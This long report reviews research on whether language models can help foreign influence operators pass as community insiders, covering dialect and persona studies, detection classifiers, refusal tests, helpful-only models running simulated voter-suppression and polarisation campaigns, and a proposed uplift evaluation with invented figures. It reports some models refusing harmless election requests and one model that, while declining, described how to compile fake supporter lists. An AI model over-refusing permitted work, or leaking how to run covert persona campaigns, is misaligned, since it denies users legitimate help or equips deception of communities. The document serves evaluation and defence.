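An identity prompt tells a model to write as a member of a group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared text written this way with text by real members and by outsiders who imagined what a member would say. The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Four models, including GPT-4, answered the same questions. The researchers used six measures, based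 on shared words, embeddings and multiple-choice summaries, to see whether the models' answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders'.

One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in America today. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' answers than to group members' answers in 23 comparisons when the models wrote as a White person, 18 when they wrote as a person with impaired vision, and 16 when they wrote as a non-binary person. On political questions, the effect was weaker for White people (15 of 48 comparisons) but appeared for women and Generation Z. It didn't appear consistently for every group, and it disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to rephrase it positively.

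In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 wrote as a person with impaired vision and mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border, which is something a sighted person might imagine a blind person saying. The researchers attribute this to the fact that writers rarely state their own identity, so text that names a group is often written by people outside it. White Americans, for example, seldom mention being white.

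If that is right, asking for a post by "an Irish person" may lead a model to draw on text about the Irish instead of text by them. It could also produce openings like "As an Irish person". Several of the Iranian posts had openings like this, although nobody has shown that a model wrote those posts. When the researchers replaced the label with names common among Black Americans, such as Darnell Pierre, the answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants.

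The models' answers also varied less than the members' on nearly every measure. The researchers tried to fix this in GPT-4 by increasing the randomness of its output, but it began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's. Low variety does little harm to a single persona, but an operator with fifty personas from one community might end up with all of them expressing the same opinion. A similar uniformity made the four Belfast accounts look coordinated.

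These results are only indirect evidence about idiom, because the models date from 2023 and most of the questions were about experiences and opinions. But one task was to write a casual comment on a friend's post, and GPT-4 used greetings such as "Hey girl!" and "Hey sis" when writing as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when writing as a White man.

### Imitating ordinary users

A "computational Turing test" replaces the human judge with a classifier. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine models write one-sentence replies to real messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit, in the style of particular users. When the models had a description of the user, the classifier distinguished their replies from real ones with at least 85 per cent accuracy on every platform. After the researchers tried several ways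 to make the replies more human, accuracy was still 70 to 80 per cent. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was no harder to detect than much smaller models.

Emotional tone remained one of the clearest differences. The researchers also found that the replies hardest to detect differed more in meaning from what the real user had written, and concluded that sounding human competes with preserving meaning. This trade-off may matter little to an operator, who has their own message to convey and doesn't need to reproduce a real user's reply.

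*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could do something harder, which was to write like one particular person. For each of 400 authors, six models received five samples of the author's writing and a summary of what to say. A separate program, trained to tell whether two texts have the same author, then compared each model's text with what the author had actually written.

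| Type of writing | Judged to be by the same author |
|---|---|
| News articles and emails | 95–97% |
| Reddit posts | 50–66% |
| Blogs | 17–21% |

The high score for news is weak evidence that the models imitated individual authors. Four of the models scored 93 to 94 per cent on news when they wrote from the summary alone, without seeing any of the author's work, so the program was probably responding to the subject or to the standard style of news reports. Blogs are closer to the writing of an online persona, and on these the samples raised the score from about 8–10 per cent to about 20 per cent. Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference.

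These scores overstate how hard the task is for an operator using an invented persona, which doesn't have to match any real person's style. The study didn't test whether a model can sound like the same person from one post to the next, which an invented persona requires.

### Why models get a community's idiom wrong

A model learns a dialect mainly from its training text, which may contain very little of it. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 collections of training text for African American English. In 11 of them, between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of documents appeared to contain the dialect. The other, a collection of educational material, had even less. The true share may be lower, because three native speakers checked a sample from one collection and found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents that software had labelled as African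 American English. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names.

Some of the genuine text is also unlike everyday speech. It includes rap lyrics, and some posts that resemble the dialect come from companies' social media accounts. Developers then filter out text that seems rude or of poor quality, and most of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to keep mainstream English than the dialect. In one collection, leaving out "is" or "are" was the most common feature of the dialect before the text was filtered with a list of banned words, and much rarer afterwards. A model trained on filtered text can therefore learn the wrong frequencies for the dialect's features.

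The next stage of training can push the model further from the dialect. Developers often train the model to write answers that get high scores from a reward model, a program that learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on the same material in mainstream English and in African American English. The reward models were on average 4 percentage points less accurate at predicting which answer was better when the material was in the dialect. They also gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English, even when the question was in the dialect.

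The evidence for lower scores is weaker than it appears because software translated the material into the dialect. Speakers had earlier rated text from one of the translation tools only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have scored the material lower because it was clumsily written. Results were mixed for texts written by people, with slightly more reward models favouring the dialect than favouring mainstream English.

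Training a model as an assistant also teaches it to be polite, helpful and cheerful. Pagan and colleagues found that models without this training were harder to tell from people. Wu and Sun suspect this training explains why GPT-4o's slang was so upbeat. In Dunlap and McCoy's study, the interviews GPT-4o mini wrote were about twice as positive as real ones on a standard measure of sentiment. Friends in most communities insult each other, complain and swear, and a model that avoids this will miss much of how they talk.

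A model asked for dialect may overuse it because its output has to show that it followed the instruction, whereas a member of the culture has nothing to prove. This may explain why raters thought some generated texts sounded more Black than real ones. Native speakers consulted for *DialectLLM* (2026) objected to informal or exaggerated features in generated dialogue, such as "ye" and "youse".

Finally, slang newer than the training text is missing altogether, though none of these studies measured how much this matters.

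Examples in the prompt can reduce some of these problems. In tests by Pagan and colleagues, adding samples of a user's writing lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Examples can also show what unfamiliar terms mean, as the ten forum posts did. But a handful of posts is too few to show that members use a feature 8 per cent of the time.

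Fine-tuning, or training a model further on chosen texts, could in principle correct the rates if the texts are typical of the community. The results so far are uneven. Fine-tuning made some of Pagan and colleagues' models harder to detect and others easier. When Wu and Sun fine-tuned Llama 3 on dictionary slang, its multiple-choice scores hardly changed.

Web search could help most with new slang and with facts, such as what to call a member of the Dáil. But a search result may define a word without showing who still uses it, and search can't find what members of a culture say only in private.

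### Differences that readers miss

In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) measured how much generated text differs from people's and how much of the difference readers notice. More than 3,800 people read short stories, each followed by one answer from a person and one from a model, and were asked to pick out either the person's or the model's. A simple classifier using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation sorted the answers correctly 98.3 per cent of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5 per cent for GPT-5.

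The human judges did much worse. The researchers measured their sensitivity on a scale where 0 means guessing. Judges looking for the model's answer scored 1.36 when GPT-4 wrote it and 0.77 when GPT-5 did. Judges looking for the person's answer scored 1.10 with GPT-4 and 0.27 with GPT-5, only a little better than guessing. GPT-5 scored about 2 as a judge on both tasks, so the text still contained plenty of clues that most people missed.

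The experiment explains how a model can fool readers and still fail a classifier test, but it doesn't show how well GPT-5 writes as an insider, because the answers were about stories and contained little slang. The counts of slang and dialect come from models released in 2025 or earlier, many of them small. Since GPT-5 was harder to detect than GPT-4, those counts may understate how well current models imitate.

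A platform could use differences that readers miss to look for generated posts, but because most posts are genuine, many of those it flagged would be genuine too. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts come from a model and that a classifier correctly labels 80 per cent of each kind. It would flag 80 generated posts and 1,980 genuine ones, so only about 4 per cent of the flagged posts would be generated. Checking many posts from each account would make detection more reliable, as in the example of the Belfast tags.

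Even a perfect classifier of this kind would detect whether a model was used, not whether the writer is an outsider. It would flag a Belfast student who had ChatGPT tidy up a post, and miss an operator in Tehran who copied a post from a Belfast local.

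## Existing tests of models for influence operations

Defenders can look for generated posts only after an operator has published them, but developers and researchers can test in advance what a model could do for an operator. Since 2020, they have tested whether a model refuses to help, whether readers think a person wrote its text, whether it changes opinions, and whether it can run a campaign by itself. In the main public tests, nobody has asked members of a community whether they think the writer is one of them.

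### GPT-3 and American divisions

In *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), Ben Buchanan and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI introduced in 2020, continued whatever text a user gave it. It excelled at writing short messages on a theme such as climate change denial, and did fairly well at rewriting news articles from another point of view.

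One of the six tasks was "narrative wedging", writing messages that push members of a racial or religious group towards some action or widen divisions. A person working with GPT-3 could write credible messages like these in minutes. But the researchers judged credibility themselves, and a message aimed at a group doesn't have to sound as if a member wrote it. GPT-3 also fell back on stereotypes and racist language. CSET raises this as an ethical concern, but it would also be a practical problem for an operator whose persona is supposed to belong to the group.

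GPT-3 came closer to in-group idiom when it imitated QAnon, a conspiracy theory built around cryptic anonymous posts. The researchers found that it copied the style easily, but they couldn't tell how potential followers would respond. Vice reported that, for ethical reasons, they didn't test the imitations on the public. The style may also be unusually easy to copy because readers expect the posts to be obscure.

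For the last task, CSET surveyed people about American foreign policy. After respondents read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by people, the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled. As with DCWeekly's articles, the effect doesn't show who readers thought had written the text.

CSET calls its results a low-end estimate, because a government would have more resources and fewer scruples. That is reasonable for volume and persuasion, but the estimate could be too high for idiom. GPT-3 did best when a skilled person wrote the prompts and edited the results, and researchers in Washington know a lot about American race and religion. Someone in St Petersburg would have to choose between the drafts without that knowledge. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes the researchers' view that no existing system could replace the entire Internet Research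 Agency.

An earlier test, reported in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), used a much narrower community. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism gave GPT-3 prompts adapted from right-wing extremist narratives and assessed whether the output was ideologically consistent, accurate and credible. Specialists who study a movement can catch many mistakes, but they may miss a stale joke that a member would notice. The centre probably could not have used real insiders, since that would have meant showing extremists new propaganda and asking which pieces they preferred.

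### British election content

By 2024 models wrote much better, and many had been trained to refuse harmful requests. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2024) tested both whether models refused such requests and how believable their writing was. The team, from the Alan Turing Institute in London, built DisElect, a set of 2,200 malicious requests for content about British elections and 50 harmless ones, and gave it to 13 models.

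Most of the models complied with most of the malicious requests. The few that refused them also refused harmless requests about elections, and were more likely to refuse when the prompt asked for a right-wing point of view. Their refusals seem to have depended more on the subject of elections than on the harm.

The researchers then ran experiments in which 2,340 people judged whether a person or a model had written the content. For almost every model released since 2022, judges failed to recognise the generated content more than half the time. Several models seemed more human than the human writers, as GPT-4.5 later did in the Turing test.

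Williams and colleagues conclude that models can produce content for even very local influence operations. The experiments support this if "local" means that the text mentions the right places. They don't show that residents would take the writer for a neighbour, because the judges were asked whether a machine wrote the text.

### Refusal tests and requests for idiom

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed current tests. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test using 600 prompts about elections. Half are harmful, such as requests for misinformation, and half are legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 per cent. Anthropic also simulates longer conversations in which a user works step by step towards an influence operation. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94 per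 cent of these and Sonnet 4.6 in 90 per cent.

Later in the year, longer conversations were still harder for models to handle than single requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the developer's report on its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (two versions of one new model with different safeguards), reports that Mythos 5.1 declined 99.67 per cent of single harmful election requests but responded appropriately in only 90 per cent of the longer election tests. In one conversation, a user kept asking for a list of supporters with fabricated identities. The model kept declining, but in doing so described how someone could compile one. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, reports that this model handled long conversations about influence operations less well than Opus 5 had.

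We can learn little about idiom from these tests, because a request for idiom usually looks innocent. "Make this sound like someone from west Belfast" could come from a novelist, a student or a campaigner who has just moved there. An operator who asks for comments one at a time, without mentioning the fake accounts, may send the same requests as a legitimate campaign. A model that refused all such requests would repeat the mistake of the cautious models in the DisElect study. Refusals also restrain only people who use a company's model with its safeguards in place, and an operator can run an openly available model on their own computer.

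### Campaigns against simulated people

Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic tested for the first time whether its models could run an influence operation without human prompting (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). The model works on simulated social media platforms, where moderators and opponents obstruct it. In one scenario, it has to run a fake grassroots campaign to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. In the other, it has to find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional, "culturally tailored" messages.

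The released models refused nearly every task. To see what the models could otherwise do, Anthropic tested "helpful-only" versions, which have had less training to refuse. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test, gives the average share of 70 success criteria that each version met. Mythos Preview met 59.5 per cent in the voting scenario and 42.1 per cent in the polarisation scenario. The older Opus 4.6 met 54.4 and 33.7 per cent. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview would still need substantial human direction and couldn't manage personas and networks effectively by itself.

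Anthropic updated the test for Opus 5 in July 2026. In the version it used for Mythos 5.1, a model creates or acquires accounts, posts, tracks the results and adapts to bans over a campaign of several simulated weeks. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reports the median score out of 32 at the hardest level.

| Helpful-only model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
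|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Anthropic compares such results with two thresholds for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10 per cent human oversight, and to build relationships, exploit trust and change beliefs over a long period without the target noticing.

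Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive. The model came close to the maximum score, so the test could no longer separate models near the threshold. Claude also played the campaign's targets, and a simulated voter's trust doesn't show that a real voter would trust the persona.

The second problem is worse for idiom than for most other skills. If Claude wrongly believes that teenagers in Belfast still use a certain word, it will probably also accept that word when it plays a Belfast teenager. A high score in the polarisation scenario therefore shows that the model can choose groups, write messages for them and keep accounts running, but not whether anyone in those groups would find the messages natural.

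Anthropic has since continued to test its models on influence campaigns. Opus 5.5 was slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1 in these tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card for the November models, lists a section on influence campaigns in its contents.

### Persuasion and manipulation with human participants

Google DeepMind has tested manipulation on people. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities the company watches for (Google DeepMind, 2025). The definition covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still includes harmful manipulation,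 alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An April 2026 review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the policy for relying on the company's own judgment with little outside accountability.

Google DeepMind (2026) describes how the company studies manipulation by AI models. Researchers record participants' attitudes on a topic, then randomly assign them to one of three conditions: a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without such explicit instructions, or a baseline without AI. They then measure attitudes again and check whether participants act differently. They study both efficacy, or whether manipulation works, and propensity, or how readily the model attempts it.

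The baseline is a strength because it separates the AI's effect from what people would have done anyway. But the study compares beliefs and behaviour, so it could find a model highly manipulative even if every participant knew they were talking to a machine.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has studied persuasion at a much larger scale. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues at the institute and several universities ran experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion and better prompts raised the models' persuasiveness more than personalising the arguments did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

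If personal details add little to an argument, local slang may not add much either. The experiment on Reddit suggested the same, since the "community aligned" comments persuaded fewer people than the generic ones. But an operator may want slang to stop readers from wondering who is behind the account, a benefit that a persuasion test would not measure.

The table compares the main tests by what they measure and by the three features that a test of passing would need.

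| Test | What it measures | Insider judges | Outsiders as operators | Baseline without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET: messages for racial and religious groups | Believability | No, researchers judged | No | No |
| Williams and colleagues: DisElect prompts | Refusal | No | No | No |
| Williams and colleagues: election content | Believability as human writing | No question about membership | No | Human-written content |
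| UK AI Security Institute: political conversations | Persuasion | No | No | Control group |
| Google DeepMind: steering study | Manipulation | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic: election and influence-operation requests | Refusal | No | No | No |
| Anthropic: simulated campaigns | Autonomous running of a campaign | No, Claude played the targets | No | No |

None of these baselines includes posts by foreigners working without a model, so none of the tests can measure a foreign operator's uplift.

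### Does passing belong among severe risks?

Companies disagree about how seriously to take this kind of misuse. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, when its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

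OpenAI said that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It also said that it forbids using its products to manipulate political views and that it continues to investigate influence operations. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

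Anthropic takes a middle position. It sets its manipulation thresholds in a separate framework that it uses to comply with laws, including the European Union's AI Act, rather than in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophic risks. The EU's code of practice for the Act names harmful manipulation as one of the systemic risks that companies must assess if they sign the code, even if their own safety policies leave it out.

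The case for exclusion is strong under OpenAI's definition, because a fake student account in Belfast doesn't cause thousands of deaths. Better slang wouldn't give that account an audience either. In the takedown reports, reach depended mostly on existing followers, and most of the operations that used models got little response. Investigators can also use evidence other than the text. CSET recommended in 2021 that defenders concentrate on infrastructure such as fake accounts, because GPT-3's writing already blended in too well. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

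One reply is that public opinion is the wrong thing to measure. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who studied a Russian campaign called Storm-1516. They tracked its invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, through social media and into Google searches. On this view, Russian operations now mainly try to change what people talk about. An operation can do that without changing anyone's mind, but it can also do it without a convincing local persona, as the Lego videos did.

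Past harm may also be a poor guide because operators haven't been using the strongest models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None of the influence operations in the report involved the Fable or Mythos models, the family that scored highest in the simulated campaigns. But the weaker models could already write fluent posts, so a stronger one might mostly help with running accounts.

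Another argument is that models could make influence operations cheaper. In 2023 Goldstein and colleagues warned in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* that easy-to-use tools could draw in propagandists who lacked technical skills. Williams and colleagues expect models to produce election content far more cheaply than older methods. Once a believable persona costs almost nothing, an operator can afford one for targets too small to justify hiring a native, such as a town council election or a single diaspora association.

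A low view count can still matter in a small community. Three hundred views are negligible in a national election, but they could include most members of a residents' group on Facebook. Such a group has no threat analysts, and Jackson says that the US government has dismantled much of its own capacity to monitor influence operations. But the residents know each other, and one of them may ask a newcomer which house they live in. Models have also been trained on less text from small communities, though GPT-5.2's colloquial Finnish suggests that this no longer protects communities whose language has a few million speakers.

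The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to OpenAI's decision on more general grounds in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He argues that a developer can't be safe by defending only against dangers it can describe in detail. This is a good reason to keep measuring persuasion and imitation, since a company that stops measuring them won't notice a sudden improvement. It is a weaker reason to call either of them severe, because the same argument would apply to almost any capability.

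On present evidence, passing as an insider doesn't meet a threshold of thousands of deaths, and the argument about small communities is based more on what operators could do than on what investigators have found. But a developer can test for a capability without considering it as dangerous as biological weapons, as Anthropic already does with its election prompts. Testing whether a model can help someone pass as an insider would also cost far less than a laboratory study of weapons.

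## How to build an evaluation of insider imitation

Nobody has yet compared how well foreigners pose as locals with and without help from an AI model. But researchers have tried most parts of such a test, mainly in sociology and in studies of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory biology, and an evaluation could combine those parts. Many of its details would be matters of judgment. The results in the worked example are invented.

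### The threat and the communities

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends basing the measure of uplift on an explicit threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. For insider imitation, the threat is an operator who has never lived in a community, runs a persona there for months, and wants members to accept it as one of their own. Company tests already partly cover the separate questions of whether the persona changes anyone's mind and whether a model can run a hundred personas by itself.

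A narrow threat model also limits what a low score means. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people experienced in running uplift studies. One warned that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule out uplift on pathways nobody studied. A model that doesn't help with posts about Belfast buses might still help with a voice message.

The result will also depend on the community. *Groups and Individuals* (Evans, Collins and colleagues, 2019) argues that outsiders should do well in imitation games if they have a lot of contact with the group and if its members vary so much that many different answers sound plausible. Evans also expected non-Christians to pass as Christians more easily in countries where Christian practice is visible everywhere. An evaluation should therefore include several communities that differ in these ways, such as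 young people in Belfast, speakers of a language with little text online, and followers of a local music scene.

Testers should get consent from each writer and judge. Because nobody can consent for everyone in Belfast, they should also find a partner, such as a youth club or a forum's moderators, to help choose the topics, object to particular tasks and see the results before publication. After the Zurich researchers' secret experiment on Reddit, testers have no excuse for skipping these steps. They should also leave out communities whose members could be endangered if the test taught anyone to imitate them, such as exile groups that a government is trying to infiltrate.

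### Four groups of writers

| Writers | What they work with | What their results show |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the community | Their own knowledge | How often judges accept genuine posts |
| Outsiders with ordinary tools | Search, dictionaries, translation, members' public posts | How well people pass without a model |
| Outsiders with a model | The same tools and a model | How much the model helps |
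| A model alone | The same instructions, with no human editing | Whether the outsider improves the model's text |

Testers need the group with ordinary tools because people can be good at imitation without help. PsyPost reports on a study in which people wrote arguments as if they were on the other side of a debate. By a relative measure, 54 per cent of the imitations about Covid-19 vaccines passed, as did 64 per cent of those about Brexit and 71 per cent of those about veganism. If 62 per cent of posts written with a model pass, that could be a large improvement or no improvement, depending on how many pass when people use ordinary tools.

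Testers can't recruit real operators, so they need stand-ins. People who write for a living and have never lived in Ireland, such as translators and marketing staff, would be better than students because they more closely resemble the staff of the Internet Research Agency. A bonus for each accepted post would motivate them. The testers should assign them to the two groups at random, while keeping the groups balanced for skill in English and experience with AI.

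Both groups need time to study the community, since the agency's staff read tens of thousands of comments before they wrote much. The group with ordinary tools should be free to copy and adapt members' posts, as the Russian Instagram accounts did in 2019. Whether that group may use modern machine translation depends on what the test is meant to measure. To learn what AI as a whole has changed, a tester would need a third group of outsiders with only the tools of, say, 2015. Someone deciding whether to release a new model needs to compare it with what operators can already use, including older models.

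People in the control group may secretly use a chatbot. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest lending these participants restricted laptops and offering an amnesty afterwards, so that anyone who broke the rules can admit it without penalty and have their data left out.

The members need instructions too, since the real Finns in the Turing test may have written too formally. Testers could ask members to write as they would to a friend, and include posts that members have already published and agreed to share. If judges accept the old posts much more often than the new ones, the test conditions have made the members sound less like themselves.

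### Harmless topics, fresh slang and planted challenges

All four groups should write about the same everyday subjects, such as a missed bin collection, a late bus or a bad football result. That way the test doesn't produce propaganda, and judges won't reject a post because they dislike its politics. But political arguments have their own idiom, so the results may not fully apply to them.

The testers should also match the posts for length. In *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021), blind people described how they cross a street, and sighted people described it as if they were blind. The genuine descriptions averaged 338 words and the imitations 184, so a judge could have done fairly well just by preferring longer answers.

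Each outsider would complete several kinds of task.

1. Ten single posts, each of which a judge reads on its own.
2. An account with at least thirty posts written over a month, which a judge reads in order.
3. A written conversation with a member, with several exchanges on different days.
4. A voice message or a short song, where the community has a recognisable accent or musical style.

The audio tasks need their own comparison groups. For a voice message, these could be locals, outsiders who mimic the accent themselves, and outsiders who use a generated voice. For a song, they would be musicians from the scene and outsiders who make music with and without AI. Judges should hear both two-second and thirty-second clips, because a mistake may not appear in two seconds. Testers must get a person's consent before cloning their voice.

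Recent changes in slang can test whether a model keeps up with a community. Shortly before the test, a panel of members would list words that people have just started or stopped using. Some tasks would then call for the new words, for example by asking for a reply to a message that contains one. The panel should keep the list secret until the writing starts so that the outsiders can't prepare.

Members should plant challenges in the conversations, because an operator can't choose the questions that real people ask. A member might mention a shop that never existed and see whether the other person claims to remember it. Another might make an insulting joke that a friend would answer with a worse one. Members should invent these challenges themselves, since a researcher may not know what a local would find strange.

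Evans and colleagues found that outsiders passed less often when teams of members, instead of individuals, wrote the questions and the genuine answers. The teams also asked more questions that tested knowledge and fewer about personal experience. An evaluation could have teams write half of the challenges, so that some are hard, and individuals write the other half, because most strangers online ask questions without consulting friends first.

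Their method also makes the game easier to run with many people. Testers can send one member's questions to a large number of outsiders, combine each outsider's answers with the genuine ones, and show the results to new judges. However, nobody can ask a follow-up question, so some conversations still have to be live.

Models may struggle most in live conversation. Geoghegan (2025), in *GIFT-AI*, describes a classroom exercise in Gothenburg in which groups of students talked to a person and to a model through intermediaries. The students usually recognised the model quickly, and they often found its attempts at youth slang "cringe". They knew that one of the two was a machine, so the exercise doesn't show how often a model would fail with people who weren't looking for one.

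### What the judges see and answer

Basoah and colleagues show one way to find insider judges. Their participants, who were paid 15 dollars an hour, first identified themselves as members of the group, then said how often they used its way of speaking, how well they understood it and how likely they were to use certain example phrases. For a city, testers could also ask when and how long each person had lived there. *PersonaFactory* (2026), a study of a system that rewrites messages in different styles, usefully asked raters to judge only language varieties they knew well.

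The main question should be whether the writer comes from the judge's own community. Judges would answer yes or no, say how confident they are, and give a reason. Only after that would they rate whether the text seems exaggerated, as *PersonaFactory* asked its raters to do, and whether they like it. These ratings must be kept separate from the main question because judges can dislike an accurate imitation.

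The main format should show judges one text at a time, because readers on social media don't get a genuine post beside each fake one. Arsal and colleagues used this format, partly because a weak genuine answer can make the imitation next to it look better. Testers could instead ask judges to pick the genuine text from several, which makes small differences easier to see. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) did this with prose in the style of 1905–1914. Experts saw one real passage and three by models. They chose the real one 56 per cent of the time, the output of a model fine-tuned on writing from the period 30 per cent of the time, and that of GPT-4o 10 per cent.

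Neither the judges nor the people who analyse their answers should know which group wrote a text. The outsiders will know whether they have a model, and this may affect how hard they try. Several judges should read each text. Sandoval and colleagues collected 8,654 judgments of 1,357 texts, or about six for each.

### The measures, with an invented example

Suppose the pass rate is 80 per cent for members' posts, 35 per cent for posts by outsiders with ordinary tools, and 62 per cent for posts by outsiders with a model.

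Uplift is the difference between the two groups of outsiders:

uplift = 62 − 35 = 27 percentage points

The gap closed is the uplift divided by the distance between unaided outsiders and members:

gap closed = (62 − 35) / (80 − 35) = 27 / 45 = 60 per cent

The share of the gap closed is easier to compare between communities, but it becomes unreliable when the gap is small. If judges accepted 60 per cent of members' posts and 55 per cent of unaided outsiders' posts, an uplift of 4 points would close 80 per cent of the 5-point gap.

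Both measures also depend on how suspicious the judges are. A detection index called d′ (pronounced "dee prime") separates suspicion from the ability to tell members and outsiders apart. To calculate it, the tester converts each pass rate into a z-score, which is the point on a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the middle, that has that share of the distribution below it. A pass rate of 50 per cent has a z-score of 0. The index is the members' z-score minus the outsiders' z-score:

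d′ = z(members' pass rate) − z(outsiders' pass rate)

| Writers | Pass rate | z-score | d′ against members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 80% | 0.842 | – |
| Outsiders with ordinary tools | 35% | −0.385 | 1.23 |
| Outsiders with a model | 62% | 0.305 | 0.54 |

At a d′ of 0, judges can't tell the groups apart. If half the posts were genuine and a judge favoured neither answer, a d′ of 1.23 would mean about 73 per cent correct answers, and a d′ of 0.54 about 61 per cent. In the street-crossing study by Arsal and colleagues, insiders had a clear advantage over the general public at spotting sighted people who pretended to be blind. Blind judges scored 0.94, sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around scored 0.68, and other sighted people scored 0.44.

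All three groups of judges in that study also tended to answer "genuine", the blind judges most of all. A shift in this tendency can change the measured uplift even if the model and the judges' skill stay the same. Suppose a news report about foreign trolls makes the judges in the example more suspicious, so that they accept only 60 per cent of members' posts. If they are still just as able to tell the groups apart, they will accept about 39 per cent of the posts written with a model and 17 per cent of those written without one. The uplift falls from 27 points to 22, while both values of d′ stay the same.

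The next question is how precise the estimates are. If each group has 40 writers and each of them writes 10 posts, that makes 400 posts per group. But one writer's posts resemble each other, so they carry less information than posts by 400 different people. With a correlation of 0.1 between the results of posts by the same writer, the effective sample is

400 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) = 400 / 1.9 ≈ 210 posts per group

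That gives a 95 per cent interval of about 18 to 36 points for the uplift, and a much wider one, roughly 43 to 77 per cent, for the gap closed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. At that level, the interval for the uplift is about 14 to 40 points, so the model in the example still clearly helped.

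These intervals assume that other judges would give the same verdicts. With only ten judges, two unusually trusting ones could shift the result. Arsal and colleagues addressed this with a statistical model that allowed for differences between judges, between writers and between texts.

### Why single posts mislead

A persona has to get through many posts without being exposed. If each post has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing it, the probability that it survives 50 posts is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. At 1 per cent per post, the probability is about 61 per cent. Pass rates of 95 and 99 per cent might look almost the same in a test of single posts, but the second persona is about eight times as likely to survive all 50.

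In practice the chances of detection aren't independent, because some operators are more careful than others. If half of the personas have a 1 per cent risk per post and the other half 9 per cent, the average is still 5 per cent, but about 31 per cent of the personas get through 50 posts undetected. An operator who runs many personas can lose the higher-risk ones and continue with the rest.

Judges should therefore read whole accounts in order, both outsiders' and members', and mark the first post that makes them doubt the writer. If each post by a real member had a 1 per cent chance of making a judge call the writer a fake, judges would wrongly accuse about 40 per cent of real members by the fiftieth post. The evaluation should therefore measure how much sooner judges suspect outsiders than members.

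### Refusals and practice

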